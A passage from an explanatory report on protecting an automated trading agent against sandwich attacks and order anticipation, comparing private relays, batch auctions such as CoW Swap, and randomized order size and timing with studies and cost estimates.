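A public swap was therefore about 95 times as likely to be sandwiched as a private one. Switching to a relay may not reduce an agent's risk that much, because the two groups of users differ. Professional traders and their bots make many of the private swaps, and they are likely to set tight tolerances and avoid bad prices on any route. Comparing the same users before and after they switched would better show the effect of switching. Mancino and Rezzoli found that 37% of users began using private routes within 60 days of first being sandwiched on a public route, but did not determine how often attackers sandwiched them afterwards.

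The count of attacks on private trades is also uncertain. Heimbach and colleagues found substantially fewer in the same months and say that gaps in the mempool archive had made some public victims look private. Their count is also stricter because it excludes bots that mainly attack public trades. But Mancino and Rezzoli's method misses attackers who buy and sell from different addresses. The data service they used had marked 19,813 private swaps as sandwiched, most of which they could not confirm. Counting all 19,813 would raise the private share to about 0.2%, which is still a fifteenth of the public share.

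The median loss in a private attack was $27, and private victims lost $409,237 in total. If the example agent faced the average risk on each route and lost $27 per attack, it would lose about $9 a day sending its ten daily trades publicly and 10 cents a day sending them privately. A relay would save it about a quarter of the $35 a day that its trades earn before running costs. An agent that trades only in large pools would save less, because few attackers would target it.

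### Where protected trades leak

Heimbach and colleagues searched for attacks on six blockchains from July 2023 to June 2026. They counted only trades that a private route or another safeguard was supposed to protect. To avoid mistaking ordinary fast trading for attacks, they kept only bots that made at least 100 sandwiches, profited from most of them, and did a substantial part of their trading this way.

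| Blockchain | Attacks on protected trades | Bots | Attackers' profit after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $345.2 million |
| Tron | 38,567 | 12 | $642,542 |
| Ethereum | 30,607 | 7 | $254,566 |
| Base | 1,889 | 4 | $2,416 |
| Arbitrum | 0 | 0 | – |
| Monad | 0 | 0 | – |

Monad's record covers only seven months, because the chain launched in November 2025. The result for Arbitrum agrees with *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), which found no sustained or economically meaningful sandwich attacks on layer-2 chains with private mempools. Attackers there usually can't guarantee that their two trades will land on either side of the victim's.

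The seven Ethereum bots probably belong to one operator, since their code is similar and related accounts created them. The researchers first checked whether builders were leaking trades. The attacks were spread across builders roughly in proportion to the blocks each had made, which suggests the trades leaked before they reached the builders.

About 63% of the victims on Ethereum appeared in the records of at least one relay auction. Some were probably exposed because their application sent the same trade to two relays. Flashbots publishes a scrambled version of each trade's identifier, while MEV Blocker shows searchers trades with their identifiers and mixes in fake ones as decoys. A searcher can scramble MEV Blocker's identifiers the same way and look for matches in Flashbots' feed to find the real trades. Among the victims with auction records, 28% appeared in both feeds.

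Blink's approved searchers don't need this trick, because they see the whole trade. Of the victims with auction records, 62% appeared in Blink's, even though the Blink data began only in August 2025. This doesn't prove that a Blink searcher carried out the attacks, because many private trades pass through auctions and a victim's trade may have leaked somewhere else.

Many of these users had little to gain from an auction. For 62% of the victims whose attacker bought in the same block, the researchers could rule out any profitable back-run on the exchanges they covered, usually because one of the tokens had no other active pool. Showing such a trade to searchers exposes it with no chance of a rebate. An agent buying a token with only one pool should therefore use full privacy, and send each trade through only one relay.

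**Discarded blocks.** Ethereum's validators sometimes reject a block that arrives too late. By then, any private trades in it are public, and they have to wait for another block. Heimbach and colleagues found 56,730 private swaps in such blocks. Attackers later sandwiched 2,875 of them, or 5%, a higher rate than for the public swaps in late 2024. These attacks are in addition to the 30,607 in the table. A relay can't protect a trade once it is public, but few trades end up in a discarded block.

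Solana's validators see trades before they enter a block, and some have shared them. Until March 2024, the software company Jito ran a service that held transactions for up to a fifth of a second and let searchers read them. During that period, half of all sandwich attacks were in blocks from validators with an unusually high share of attacks. Jito then closed the service, and organizations that direct customers' deposits to validators stopped supporting those they suspected. By the last period, from October 2025, validators with an unusually high share accounted for 2% of attacks. But the total number of attacks rose from about 9,000 a day before the closure to 46,000 in late 2024, and was still about 20,000 a day in the last period.

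Validators may still be a problem, according to more recent allegations. *Quants are paying $4,000 a month to front-run Solana trades* (Wise, 2026) reports a claim by Andrei Vacariu of Corvus Labs that validators sell early access to trades, with prices starting at about $1,000 a month. He says the validator company Everstake sells the resulting data feed for $4,000 a month. Everstake replies that it filters the data to prevent such attacks and doesn't encourage them. Heimbach and colleagues' study can't confirm or refute the claim, because its data end in June 2026 and the dated payments in Wise's report began in July.

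Attacks on Solana became less concentrated among validators but more concentrated among users of certain trading applications. Users of one application, Axiom, made up at least 37% of victims in each quarter from the spring of 2025, between 14 and 21 times Axiom's share of all swaps. Part of the excess may arise because Axiom's users often buy thinly traded tokens. Some victims of attacks that hit several people may also have been caught by chance, and counting only attacks with a single victim cuts the excess by about half.

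Axiom had marked 98.5% of its attacked users' trades with a Jito setting meant to stop others from trading ahead of them. The setting works only within groups of transactions that searchers send through Jito, and most of the attacks probably used another path. An agent's owner should therefore check which attacks a protection setting covers before relying on it.

The other two chains had different weaknesses. On Tron, attackers probably watched the public mempool and tried to get their own trades to the block producer before the victim's. On Base, a software fault exposed pending trades for about two weeks in August 2023. Later bots on Base mostly attacked victims whose behavior was predictable, and a relay can't prevent those attacks.

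### Less risk or a different risk

This evidence could mean that relays remove most of the danger. On Ethereum, Heimbach and colleagues counted 1.79 million sandwiches of public trades over the three years, 58 times as many as on protected trades, even though the public share of swaps fell from 60% to below 20%. Attackers therefore ignored most of the growing number of private trades. Those who did attack private trades had less information. Only 0.25% of their sandwiches fitted tightly around the victim's trade, and about 8% made no profit even before fees, compared with 1% in the public mempool.

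Relays can also be seen as replacing a risk from strangers with a risk from companies that the user has to trust. Attackers made $345 million on Solana even though it had no general public mempool. Arbitrum and Base have similar designs, but only Base leaked. A low attack rate in the past therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate in the future. In April 2026, attacks on private Ethereum trades briefly averaged 698 a day, about 12 times the usual level for that period.

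The first reading fits the losses on Ethereum better, and a relay is worth using there for any trade large enough to attract an attacker. At the average risk, a relay would cost the example agent more than it saved only if it delayed or lost several of the agent's trades each day. On Solana, private forwarding is already normal and has not kept attackers out, so an agent there needs small orders, large pools or another defense, such as a batch auction.

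The second reading is a reason to keep a tight slippage tolerance even on a private route. The pool enforces the tolerance, so the limit holds even if a relay, builder or application leaks the trade. With a tolerance of 0.5%, a sandwich attack can take at most about $25 from a $5,000 purchase. An owner who raises the tolerance to 3% because the route is private could lose up to $150 if the trade leaked.

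## Trading only through batch auctions

A batch auction collects orders for a set period and fills them together at one price, so nobody in the batch gains by being first. This makes trading ahead of an order less profitable even for someone who knows about it, whereas a private relay works by hiding the order from people who might trade ahead.

### How a batch sets one price

Suppose five orders for a stock arrive during one batch, and nobody can see anyone else's order until the batch closes:

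| Order | Shares | Limit price |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys | 50 | At most $100.04 |
| Buyer B | 40 | At most $100.01 |
| Buyer C | 60 | At most $99.99 |
| Seller D | 30 | At least $99.98 |
| Seller E | 80 | At least $100.01 |

The exchange then works out how many shares could trade at each price. *Optimal Rebate Design* (2025) explains that the exchange chooses the price at which the most shares trade.

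| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $99.99 | 150 | 30 | 30 |
| $100.00 | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| $100.01 | 90 | 110 | 90 |
| $100.02 | 50 | 110 | 50 |

The price is therefore $100.01 for everyone. The agent and B buy all the shares they wanted, D sells all 30, and E sells 60 of its 80. C's order and E's last 20 shares can wait for the next batch.

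The result would be the same if the orders had arrived in any other sequence. Under the standard design that *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes, if two sellers had both asked for exactly $100.01, the exchange would have divided the 60 shares between them in proportion to their order sizes. A trader who tried to buy just before the agent and resell just after it in the same batch would buy and sell at the same price and earn nothing.

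A short batch doesn't protect an agent with predictable habits. If each batch lasts one second, a trader who expects the agent's regular ten o'clock order can still buy shares in an earlier batch and then offer them at a higher price.

### The case for batching stock trades

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that stock exchanges should replace continuous trading with an auction about every tenth of a second, mainly because continuous trading creates a race for speed. When the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500 jumps, existing offers to sell the matching index fund become too cheap. The firm that posted an offer tries to cancel it, while many fast traders try to buy first. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the firm loses money if any purchase order arrives before its cancellation, which is what usually happens. Firms make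 up for these losses by quoting wider spreads, which all investors pay.

In a batch auction, the firm can cancel its order at any time before the batch closes. Traders who want the shares have to outbid each other, so they compete on price instead of speed. Suppose one trader is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than the rest, and a batch closes every tenth of a second. The lead matters only if the news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second before the batch closes, about one time in 1,000.

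An agent that buys at the quoted price would benefit from narrower spreads. An agent that posts its own offers would benefit less, because a language model may take minutes to revise an offer after news. During that time, other traders would have hundreds of batches in which to accept the outdated offer.

Taiwan provides the best real test of the argument. Its stock exchange had matched orders every five seconds since 2014, and was the only major market to do so throughout the trading day, according to BloombergQuint's *Taiwan Rolls Out New Trading System at Precisely Wrong Time*. It switched to continuous trading in March 2020. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) found that losses to better-informed traders then rose substantially, and savings on other trading costs offset only part of the increase.

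Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compared Taiwan with Hong Kong and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, reporting narrower spreads, more trading and more stable prices after Taiwan switched to continuous trading. Citadel Securities is a market maker with a commercial interest in continuous trading, though its conclusion isn't necessarily wrong. The switch coincided with the start of the pandemic, which changed spreads and trading volumes everywhere, so neither study can isolate the effect of batching with much confidence.

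Other critics doubt that short batches would change much. In *Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, Jagannathan matched a sequence of orders from a continuous market in one-second batches and got nearly the same trades and prices. One-minute batches made price crashes much less severe. The test kept the orders fixed, so it can't show whether firms would quote better prices if they no longer feared the race. *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015) argues that an exchange would have to clear about once an hour to make prices noticeably more stable, and that people might then trade elsewhere between auctions. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) adds that batches have their own drawbacks, because traders have to wait and can't be sure of a trade.

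*Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that the major exchanges have not replaced continuous trading with batch auctions. Some European venues run the two side by side, including Cboe Europe, Deutsche Börse's Xetra and the London Stock Exchange Group's Turquoise. Turquoise holds auctions at random moments every few seconds and fills orders at the midpoint between the best bid and ask. ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, found that continuous trading on public order books declined between 2022 and 2025, while closing auctions, frequent batch auctions and trading directly with dealers grew. The investor group Better Finance (2026) quotes ESMA's figures for regulated markets, where the continuous share fell from about 35% of turnover to 27%.

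In the United States, the exchange IEX addressed the same race by delaying all incoming orders by 350 microseconds. The owner of an agent at an ordinary US broker therefore can't limit it to frequent batch auctions, though US exchanges open and close each day with an auction.

### Signed orders and competing solvers

An agent that trades on a blockchain can choose to use batch auctions. The best-known system is CoW Protocol, which people use through the trading site CoW Swap. The agent signs an order instead of sending a transaction to a particular pool. The order states which tokens to exchange, the worst acceptable price and when the order expires. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) points out that this separates the agent's decision from carrying it out.

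Companies called solvers then compete to fill the order. Each has about two seconds to propose a solution, according to *Hybrid Genetic Algorithm for Optimal User Order Routing* (Marfinetz, 2025). The winner is the solver whose proposal gives users the most, and it completes the trade on the blockchain. A solver can trade with one or more pools, supply the tokens itself or match users with each other. "CoW" is short for "coincidence of wants", which is when one user is selling what another wants to buy. If one user sells 5 ETH and another buys 5 ETH in the same batch, they can trade at one price without paying a pool's fee.

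Andrea Canidio and Robin Fritsch have proposed batch trading for automated pools as a response to sandwich attacks. In the earlier sandwich example, the attacker made $202 before fees from the agent's $20,000 purchase. If both of the attacker's trades are in the same batch as the agent's, they execute at the same price and cancel out. The attacker earns nothing, and the agent pays what it would have paid without the attack.

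Charging everyone in a batch the same price does not protect the agent if the attacker can sell in a later batch. Suppose the pool charges everyone in a batch the average price of their combined purchase. An attacker who spends $10,126 in the agent's batch and sells in the next one still makes about $100 before fees if nobody else trades. Normally, other traders would prevent this by selling ETH into the same batch as soon as its price rose above the $2,000 quoted elsewhere. The attacker would then have bought at about $2,000 and be unable to sell at a higher price.

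Batch auctions need enough competition to keep the batch price close to the outside price. The defense also works better if orders stay hidden until the batch closes, and the auction operator must not use them to trade elsewhere first. Zhang, Yang and Zhang (2024) note in *RediSwap* that a uniform price eliminates sandwich attacks within a block but not every form of manipulation.

### When a batch holds one order

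Most batches on CoW Swap are too small for a common price to matter. Zhang, Yang and Zhang collected 663,831 CoW Swap orders from September 2023 to August 2024 and found that 76.94% of batches held a single order and another 17.6% held two. The share of orders that traded alone was lower, at a little under 60%, because larger batches contain more orders. Two orders in the same batch may also involve different tokens and have no effect on each other.

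The same researchers found that solvers filled between 12.5% and 17.7% of CoW Swap orders from their own tokens, without using a pool. On UniswapX, a competing system, the figure was over 84%. The researchers did not count trades matched between two users, but inferred from the size of the batches that such matches are very rare.

An order that is alone in its batch still has some protection. The agent sends it to the auction instead of the public mempool, and the program that settles the trade enforces the limit price. On CoW Swap, solvers also have to beat each other's offers, because only the best proposal wins. On UniswapX, any solver that meets the user's limit can fill the order, so solvers have less reason to offer more. Zhang, Yang and Zhang replayed past trades through an exchange they had designed, and its prices were better than UniswapX's in 89% of cases but only comparable to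 CoW Swap's.

A solver that uses a pool still has to send a transaction, and an attacker who sees it in time could sandwich it. *Quantifying Sub-Optimality in Routing for Automated Market Makers* (Xi and Moallemi, 2026) examined trades between ETH and USDC in four Uniswap pools from March 2024 to July 2025, and such attacks almost never happened in that sample. The table compares CoW Swap with four routers, which are programs that choose pools for a user's trade.

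| Route | Trades | Share sandwiched |
|---|---|---|
| CoW Swap | 42,900 | 0.002% (one trade) |
| 1inch v5 | 87,300 | 0.05% |
| Uniswap's Universal Router | 585,000 | 0.2% |
| 1inch v4 | 51,000 | 1.6% |
| Odos v2 | 3,390 | 3.5% |

Xi and Moallemi attribute CoW Swap's result to batch auctions and private handling of orders, but their data can't show how much each contributed. Most batches in the earlier data held only one order, so private handling and competition between solvers probably account for most of the result. If so, CoW Swap's protection depends on trusting solvers, who see orders before filling them, much as a private relay's protection depends on trusting the relay.

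### Whether solvers get better prices

An agent could also use an auction because solvers find better prices. Yuminaga, Chen and Sui (2025), in *Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes*, tested this on CoW Swap, UniswapX and another solver system, 1inch Fusion, using trades from August 2023 to February 2024. For each trade, they simulated what the user would have received from a single Uniswap pool at the start of the same block, after fees:

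improvement = (amount from solver − amount from pool) ÷ amount from pool

They made the comparison with two kinds of pool, Uniswap V2 and V3. V2 spreads its reserves over all possible prices, as in the earlier examples. V3 lets the pool's investors concentrate their reserves near the current price, so a trade moves the price less.

For trades between ETH and USDC, the solver systems consistently outperformed the V2 pool. Above 100 ETH, or $200,000 at the price used in the earlier examples, the improvement was at least 100 basis points, and CoW Swap's largest trades gained more than 500. Improvements over the V3 pool were much smaller. CoW Swap improved on it by more than 20 basis points for the largest trades, 1inch Fusion by 5 to 10, and UniswapX by 0 to 10. For small trades the results varied widely, and 1inch Fusion and UniswapX often did worse than the pool.

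The results were different for PEPE, a token based on an internet meme. On CoW Swap, purchases and sales worth less than 1 ETH gave users over 500 basis points more than the V3 pool did, and the advantage shrank as trades grew. But most PEPE was in the V2 pool, which held $10 million while the V3 pool fell from $5 million to $2 million. Compared with the V2 pool, small trades on CoW Swap gained almost nothing. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from avoiding the V3 pool, which a sensible router would also have avoided.

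The study's main weakness is that its benchmark uses one pool at a time, while an ordinary router can split a trade among several. The study also leaves out orders that no solver filled. Subsidies, including 16 million of CoW's own tokens a year, may also have helped solvers offer better prices.

Xi and Moallemi used a stricter benchmark, the best possible split of each trade among the four pools. Across 2.98 million trades between ETH and USDC, users received 2.02 basis points less than the best route would have given them after network fees. Most of the loss came from using too few pools. Among trades that nobody sandwiched, CoW Swap's were typically the closest to the best route.

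Choosing the best route from pool data that was one block (about 12 seconds) old also increased the shortfall, by 1.29 basis points before network fees and 1.78 after them. An agent that plans its own routes faces the same problem, and if it trades $50,000 a day, an extra 1.29 basis points would cost it $6.45 a day. CoW Swap's results depended less on the most recent data than those of Odos and Uniswap's router did.

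### Fees and competition among solvers

In December 2025 CoW Protocol introduced a fee based on the value of each trade. Ruiyang Zhang (2026), in *Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges*, puts the fee at about 2 basis points. Since February 2026 the fee has been 0.3 basis points for pairs whose prices move together, such as two dollar-backed tokens.

The same reform tied each solver's maximum reward to the fees from the orders it fills, which made large orders more valuable to win. The largest solver's share of trading value rose from about 30% to 40%, while the number of active solvers stayed at about 22. Ruiyang Zhang measured competition with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares, which equals 1 when one solver has the whole market. The index rose by 0.085 for orders above $100,000 but fell by 0.052 for orders between $1,000 and $10,000, so solvers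 compete more evenly than before for orders of the example agent's size.

Ruiyang Zhang found no change in the average price that users received, but the test could reliably detect only changes of about 7 basis points or more. A smaller change could still matter a great deal to the example agent, whose profit margin is 4 basis points. Other systems have fewer competitors. Yuminaga and colleagues found that two firms filled more than 90% of UniswapX's volume in their data.

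### What waiting does to a market

Trading in batches delays the agent's trade and changes how other people trade. *FirstSwap* (Diamond, Elsheimy and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which traders can buy from a pool while the price on an outside exchange keeps moving. In the model's batch auction, traders all wait until the last moment and buy only if the price is then favorable. The investors who own the pool can't react, so they tend to sell just when the token has become more valuable. If these losses drive investors out, everyone else's trades move the price more.

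FirstSwap is a proposed exchange that rewards people for trading early. A trader quickly receives an approval, which guarantees that the trade will go through within its limit price when the block is complete. The exchange then executes the approved trades in order of their limit prices, so whoever builds the block can't choose the sequence. In the simplest version of the model, where the outside price moves gradually, the chance that a given buyer trades differs between the two designs by this ratio:

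chance in FirstSwap ÷ chance in a batch auction = 2 × e^(−1 ÷ (1 + κ))

κ is the rate at which the pool's price rises with each purchase, divided by the rate at which valuations fall from the keenest buyer to the least keen. When κ is 1, a buyer is about 21% more likely to trade in FirstSwap than in the batch auction, but the batch auction completes more trades when κ is below about 0.44.

Diamond and colleagues conclude that when prices move gradually, FirstSwap is better than a batch auction for the pool's investors and better at getting tokens to the people who value them most. After a sudden large jump, traders race to buy instead of waiting, and the model doesn't show which design is better without further assumptions. These results are theoretical, apply to a market with a very large number of small traders, and don't measure what an individual agent would earn.

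### What the auction costs the example agent

The example agent trades $50,000 a day and makes a $20 profit, so each extra basis point costs it $5, or a quarter of that profit. CoW's fee of 2 basis points costs it $10, or half. The lower rate for pairs whose prices move together would cost only $1.50, but an agent is unlikely to find an edge of 15 basis points in those pairs.

The cost of waiting depends on how quickly the agent's edge disappears. Yuminaga and colleagues could not measure how long CoW Swap's users wait, because the blockchain doesn't record when they submit orders. Suppose the auction adds 30 seconds and the edge shrinks by half over a fixed period, its half-life. The agent then loses this much of its 15 basis points:

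loss = 15 × (1 − 2^(−wait ÷ half-life))

| Half-life of the edge | Loss per trade | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4.4 basis points | $22 |
| 10 minutes | 0.5 basis points | $2.55 |
| 1 hour | 0.1 basis points | $0.43 |

Waiting for the next auction makes a strategy unprofitable if its edge halves every minute, but barely affects one based on hourly or daily prices. For news trades, the delay adds to the time the agent spends checking the story.

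Some orders will also expire unfilled. Missing an average trade costs the agent $3.50, but the missed trades are likely to be better than average. If the agent is buying a token because it expects the price to rise, the order is most likely to fail when the price rises before a solver can fill it. The agent can set a looser limit, but then it risks paying more when the order fills.

Suppose the edge has a half-life of ten minutes and one of the ten daily orders expires. The agent pays $9 in fees on the other nine, loses about $2.30 to waiting and gives up $3.50 on the missed trade. These costs total $14.80 a day and leave it with $5.20. To offset them, the auction's prices would have to be about 3.3 basis points better than those of the agent's alternative.

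For ETH and USDC, that is more than the 2.02 basis points that perfect routing would have saved the average user. Protection from sandwich attacks doesn't make up the difference, because a private relay prevents most of them without a volume fee. The auction is more likely to be worth its cost for larger trades, or for tokens whose reserves are spread over many pools. The agent's software can therefore request a solver's quote, subtract the fee and the expected cost of waiting, and use the auction only when the result beats a direct trade through a relay.

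In stock auctions, waiting costs the agent almost nothing because the batches are short. If the agent can use an auction that fills orders at the midpoint, it saves half the spread, which was 2 basis points in the first example, or $1 per trade. An unfilled order costs $3.50 if the agent gives up on it, so the auction is worthwhile if it fills more than about 78% of orders. If the agent can send unfilled orders to the continuous market, a lower fill rate may be enough.

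An agent that trades only through batch auctions also has fewer assets and strategies to choose from. Professional market makers tend to avoid the most obscure tokens, so solvers have to fill orders for them from the same small pools that the agent could have used directly. Arbitrage between two markets becomes risky, because one trade may go through while the other is still waiting for its batch. Market making is also harder if the agent has to leave its offers unchanged until a batch closes. An agent with a slow strategy, such as following long-term trends or rebalancing a portfolio once a week, loses almost nothing by waiting but still pays the fee.

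## Randomizing the size and timing of orders

A relay hides an order only until it trades, and a batch auction hides its exact timing only within the batch. Afterwards the trade is usually public, and someone who has watched several of an agent's trades may be able to predict the next one. An agent can make prediction harder by randomly varying the size and timing of its orders. This costs money, and it is worthwhile only if someone is watching the orders and can profit from what they learn.

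### How others find a large order

An investor who wants to buy 100,000 shares rarely places a single order, because it would move the price too much. Software splits the order into pieces, usually on a simple schedule. *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (2025) describes three common schedules: equal pieces at regular intervals (TWAP, for time-weighted average price), pieces that follow the market's usual pattern of volume (VWAP), and a constant share of current trading volume. On the Tokyo Stock Exchange, a large order typically runs at a nearly constant rate, according to *The "double" square-root law* (2025). An order for 0.01% of a day's volume takes about 200 seconds, and one for 10% takes about 90 minutes.

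The pattern is sometimes visible on an ordinary price chart. On July 19, 2012, the shares of Coca-Cola, IBM, McDonald's and Apple rose and fell in the same half-hourly sawtooth. In *Order anticipation around predictable trades*, Sağlam (2020) thinks a scheduled algorithm probably caused it. One of Coca-Cola's lows came a few minutes early, as it would if other traders had noticed the pattern and started trading on it.

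How these traders profit depends on why the large investor is buying. If the investor has no special information, as when a fund invests new deposits, the traders can buy early and sell to the investor at a higher price before the price falls back. If the investor does have special information, the traders can buy alongside and keep the shares until the price reflects it. Both practices raise the price the large investor pays. Yang and Zhu (2020), in *Back-Running*, call the second one back-running, although it differs from the harmless back-runs that relays auction.

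*Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) calls it "all but impossible" to identify real large orders accurately from anonymous trade data. But a follower can still profit if its guesses are right often enough across many orders. Some followers also have better information. Yang and Zhu cite evidence that brokers have leaked clients' orders to their best customers. On a blockchain, the sender's address often reveals the order. Barone and Lillo (2026), in *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade*, reconstructed 4.3 million split orders on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid by grouping trades from the same address.

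### Why a predictable order gives information away

Yang and Zhu model a market with two trading periods. In the simplest version, one investor knows what a stock is really worth. In the first period, the investor and some ordinary traders place orders, and a market maker who sees only the total sets the price at the best estimate of the stock's value. Other traders, called followers, then each see the investor's first order plus a random error. In the second period, the investor, the followers and a new group of ordinary traders all trade, and the market maker sets the price the same way.

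The investor's first order has two parts:

first order = b × (v − p₀) + z

Here v is the true value, p₀ is the starting price, b is the number of shares the investor buys per dollar of mispricing, and z is a random number that only the investor knows.

Suppose the investor leaves out z, b is 5,000, and the followers see the first order exactly. When they see a purchase of 10,000 shares, they divide by 5,000 and learn that the stock is worth $2 more than the starting price. They now know everything the investor knows, and in the second period they compete for the remaining profit.

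Adding z makes this calculation less certain, since a purchase of 10,000 shares might reflect $2 of mispricing, or $1 and a large random number. The followers therefore trade less on what they see. The investor, who knows z, can also profit from their mistakes. If z was positive, for example, the followers overestimate the stock's value and push the second price too high, and the investor can trade against them. In equilibrium, this gain exactly offsets what the random part costs in the first period, so the investor has no reason to prefer one value of z over another.

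Huddart, Hughes and Levine were the first to show a result of this kind, in 2001. They modeled a single company insider whose trades become public immediately after they are filled, and found that the only equilibrium includes random noise. Yang and Zhu extended the result to followers who see the order imperfectly and worked out how accurate their signals must be before noise is worthwhile. With one investor and equal amounts of ordinary trading in both periods, the best amount of noise is:

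variance of z ÷ variance of ordinary trading = (J − 4θ) ÷ (J + 2 + 4θ) − 1 ÷ (1 + 4θ ÷ J + ((J + 2 + 4θ) ÷ (J + 1))²)

J is the number of followers, and θ is the variance of their signal error divided by the variance of ordinary trading. If the right-hand side is zero or negative, the investor should add no noise. The next table applies the formula to a stock whose ordinary trading has a standard deviation of 10,000 shares per period. The second and third columns assume that followers see the order perfectly.

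| Followers | Informed part of the first order (standard deviation) | Random part (standard deviation) | Signal error above which noise stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,500 shares | 1,600 shares | 1,800 shares |
| 3 | 6,200 shares | 4,600 shares | 5,900 shares |
| 10 | 6,800 shares | 6,100 shares | 12,000 shares |

With a single follower, the investor should add only a little noise, and only if that follower sees the order very clearly. With ten followers, nearly half of the order's variance should be random, and adding noise is still worthwhile when the followers' errors are larger than the usual swings in ordinary trading. When there are many followers, better signals can reduce their profits and raise the investor's, because the investor responds with more noise and each follower's own errors add badly informed orders that the investor can trade against.

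The case for randomizing orders is stronger when followers are faster. *Trading Large Orders in the Presence of Multiple High-Frequency Anticipatory Traders* (Xu and Cheng, 2024) models followers who trade once between an investor's two orders and again when the second arrives. In the second trade, some continue in the investor's direction, while others, who dislike holding shares, sell back what they bought. In this model, the investor should randomize whenever there are more than three followers. With three or fewer, a predictable order can be best, but only if all of them sell back their shares.

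These are small models. The investor knows the stock's value, trades only twice and faces followers who know the investor's general strategy. Yang and Zhu say they could not solve a version with more periods. They suggest that, in practice, an investor would add noise by using irregular order sizes, intervals or speeds.

### What the noise costs

If an order moves the price in proportion to its size, the impact cost grows with the square of the size, because a larger order pays a larger price change on more shares. For an order of q shares, the cost is k × q², where k is a constant. Suppose the agent trades an average of Q shares but varies the size at random, with a standard deviation of σ. The average cost is then:

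average cost = k × (Q² + σ²)

When impact cost is k times the square of order size, varying the size around a fixed average adds k × σ² to the average cost, where σ is the standard deviation of the size. If 1,000 shares cost $10 in impact, k is $10 ÷ 1,000,000, and a standard deviation of 300 shares adds $0.90. For example, an agent that picks 700 or 1,300 shares with equal probability pays $4.90 for the small order and $16.90 for the large one, an average of $10.90. The average rises because the large order costs $6.90 more than a 1,000-share order, while the small one saves only $5.10.

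The added cost is (σ ÷ Q)² times the impact cost, so varying the size by 10% adds only 1%, while varying it by 50% adds 25%. Studies of large split orders usually find that the price change grows with the square root of size rather than in proportion to it. If that also held for each separate order, the same coin toss would add about $0.34 instead of $0.90.

Random timing costs the agent part of its edge, as waiting for a batch auction does. Suppose the example agent waits a random time of up to ten minutes before each of its ten daily trades:

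| Half-life of the edge | Average loss per trade | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4.2 basis points | $20.90 |
| 1 hour | 0.8 basis points | $4.17 |
| One trading day (6.5 hours) | 0.1 basis points | $0.66 |

For the fastest of these strategies, the delay costs more than the agent's $20 profit. The price will also move for unrelated reasons while the agent waits, but those moves help the agent as often as they hurt it.

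### When a fixed plan is always cheaper

Campbell and Nutz (2026), in *Randomization in Optimal Execution Games*, prove a result that seems to contradict Yang and Zhu. They model several traders who each have a position to sell by a deadline. Every sale lowers the price for everyone, and the effect fades over time. Some versions of this game have no equilibrium in fixed strategies, and other researchers had asked whether randomizing would produce one, as it does in many games.

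Campbell and Nutz show that a trader who randomizes can always do strictly better by replacing the random plan with its average. Suppose a trader tosses a coin to decide whether to sell 700 shares now and 300 later, or 300 now and 700 later. With the cost formula above, and ignoring any impact that carries over from the first sale, either plan costs $5.80. The average plan, selling 500 each time, costs $5.00. The proof extends this argument to continuous trading and to impact that fades gradually. No equilibrium contains a random strategy, because anyone who randomizes could switch to a cheaper plan.

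The two results differ because opponents can observe different things. Campbell and Nutz's traders know each other's general plans, but during trading they do not see how anyone's random choices turned out, either directly or through the price. They can respond only to the average plan, so the noise adds cost without changing anyone's behavior. Yang and Zhu's followers see a signal of the actual first order and trade on it, so noise can mislead them. Campbell and Nutz's traders also have no private information about the asset's value, so their orders have less to reveal.

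Real markets lie between these cases. Campbell and Nutz describe their assumption as a limiting case in which prices are so noisy that traders learn almost nothing from them about each other. A 50-share order in a large US stock is close to that limit, unlike the orders of a fund that spends two days buying 5% of a company's daily volume.

### Evidence from stock markets

Sağlam tested whether orders traded in a regular pattern cost more, using over 20,000 large orders in S&P 500 stocks from January 2011 to March 2012. The orders came from 146 investors and averaged about $1 million each, and one broker executed them all with the same type of algorithm. Sağlam measured regularity by how little the sizes of each order's pieces varied, how little the time between pieces varied, and how closely the total traded followed a straight line over time.

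Orders that were one standard deviation more regular cost 1.6 to 1.8 basis points more, after allowing for other causes of impact. That is large compared with the median order's cost of 2.7 basis points. Regularity cost less when either of two outside events made orders harder to anticipate, which supports the view that followers were responsible. One was a US market regulator's rule that stopped trading firms from sending orders to exchanges without a broker's risk checks. The other was an increase in ordinary trading, which makes patterns harder to find. This evidence is stronger than the correlation alone, though nobody assigned the schedules at random.

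van Kervel and Menkveld (2017), in *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders*, could watch the followers themselves. Four large investors gave them records of their trades in 30 Swedish stocks, and the exchange published the names of the firms behind each trade. Their sample has 5,136 large orders from 2011 to 2013, worth $2.2 million on average, with 156 pieces each. They compared these with the trades of ten high-frequency firms, which use very fast computers and hold positions only briefly.

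At first the fast firms took the other side of the large orders, selling while the investor bought, which helps the investor. When an order ran for more than about seven hours, they bought back what they had sold and went on buying. They did not do this in a comparison sample with similar market conditions but no large order. The investors seem to have noticed, because their share of trading then fell by about half.

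When the fast firms traded one standard deviation more in the same direction as an order, the order cost $4,480 more, or about 20 basis points of an average order. The firms' own gross profit rose by only $850, so most of the extra cost did not go to them. The cost may have been higher partly because the firms joined the best-informed orders, whose prices would have risen anyway. Van Kervel and Menkveld do not claim that the fast firms caused the extra cost.

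The average order in Sweden took a little over four hours, so many finished before the fast firms changed direction. A trading agent can therefore finish its orders sooner instead of adding noise, although this raises market impact. Another study, *Do High-Frequency Traders Anticipate Buying and Selling Pressure?* (2020), found that some fast firms consistently buy before other investors buy and sell before they sell. The effect is stronger when those investors find it harder to disguise their orders.

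### Announcing the order instead

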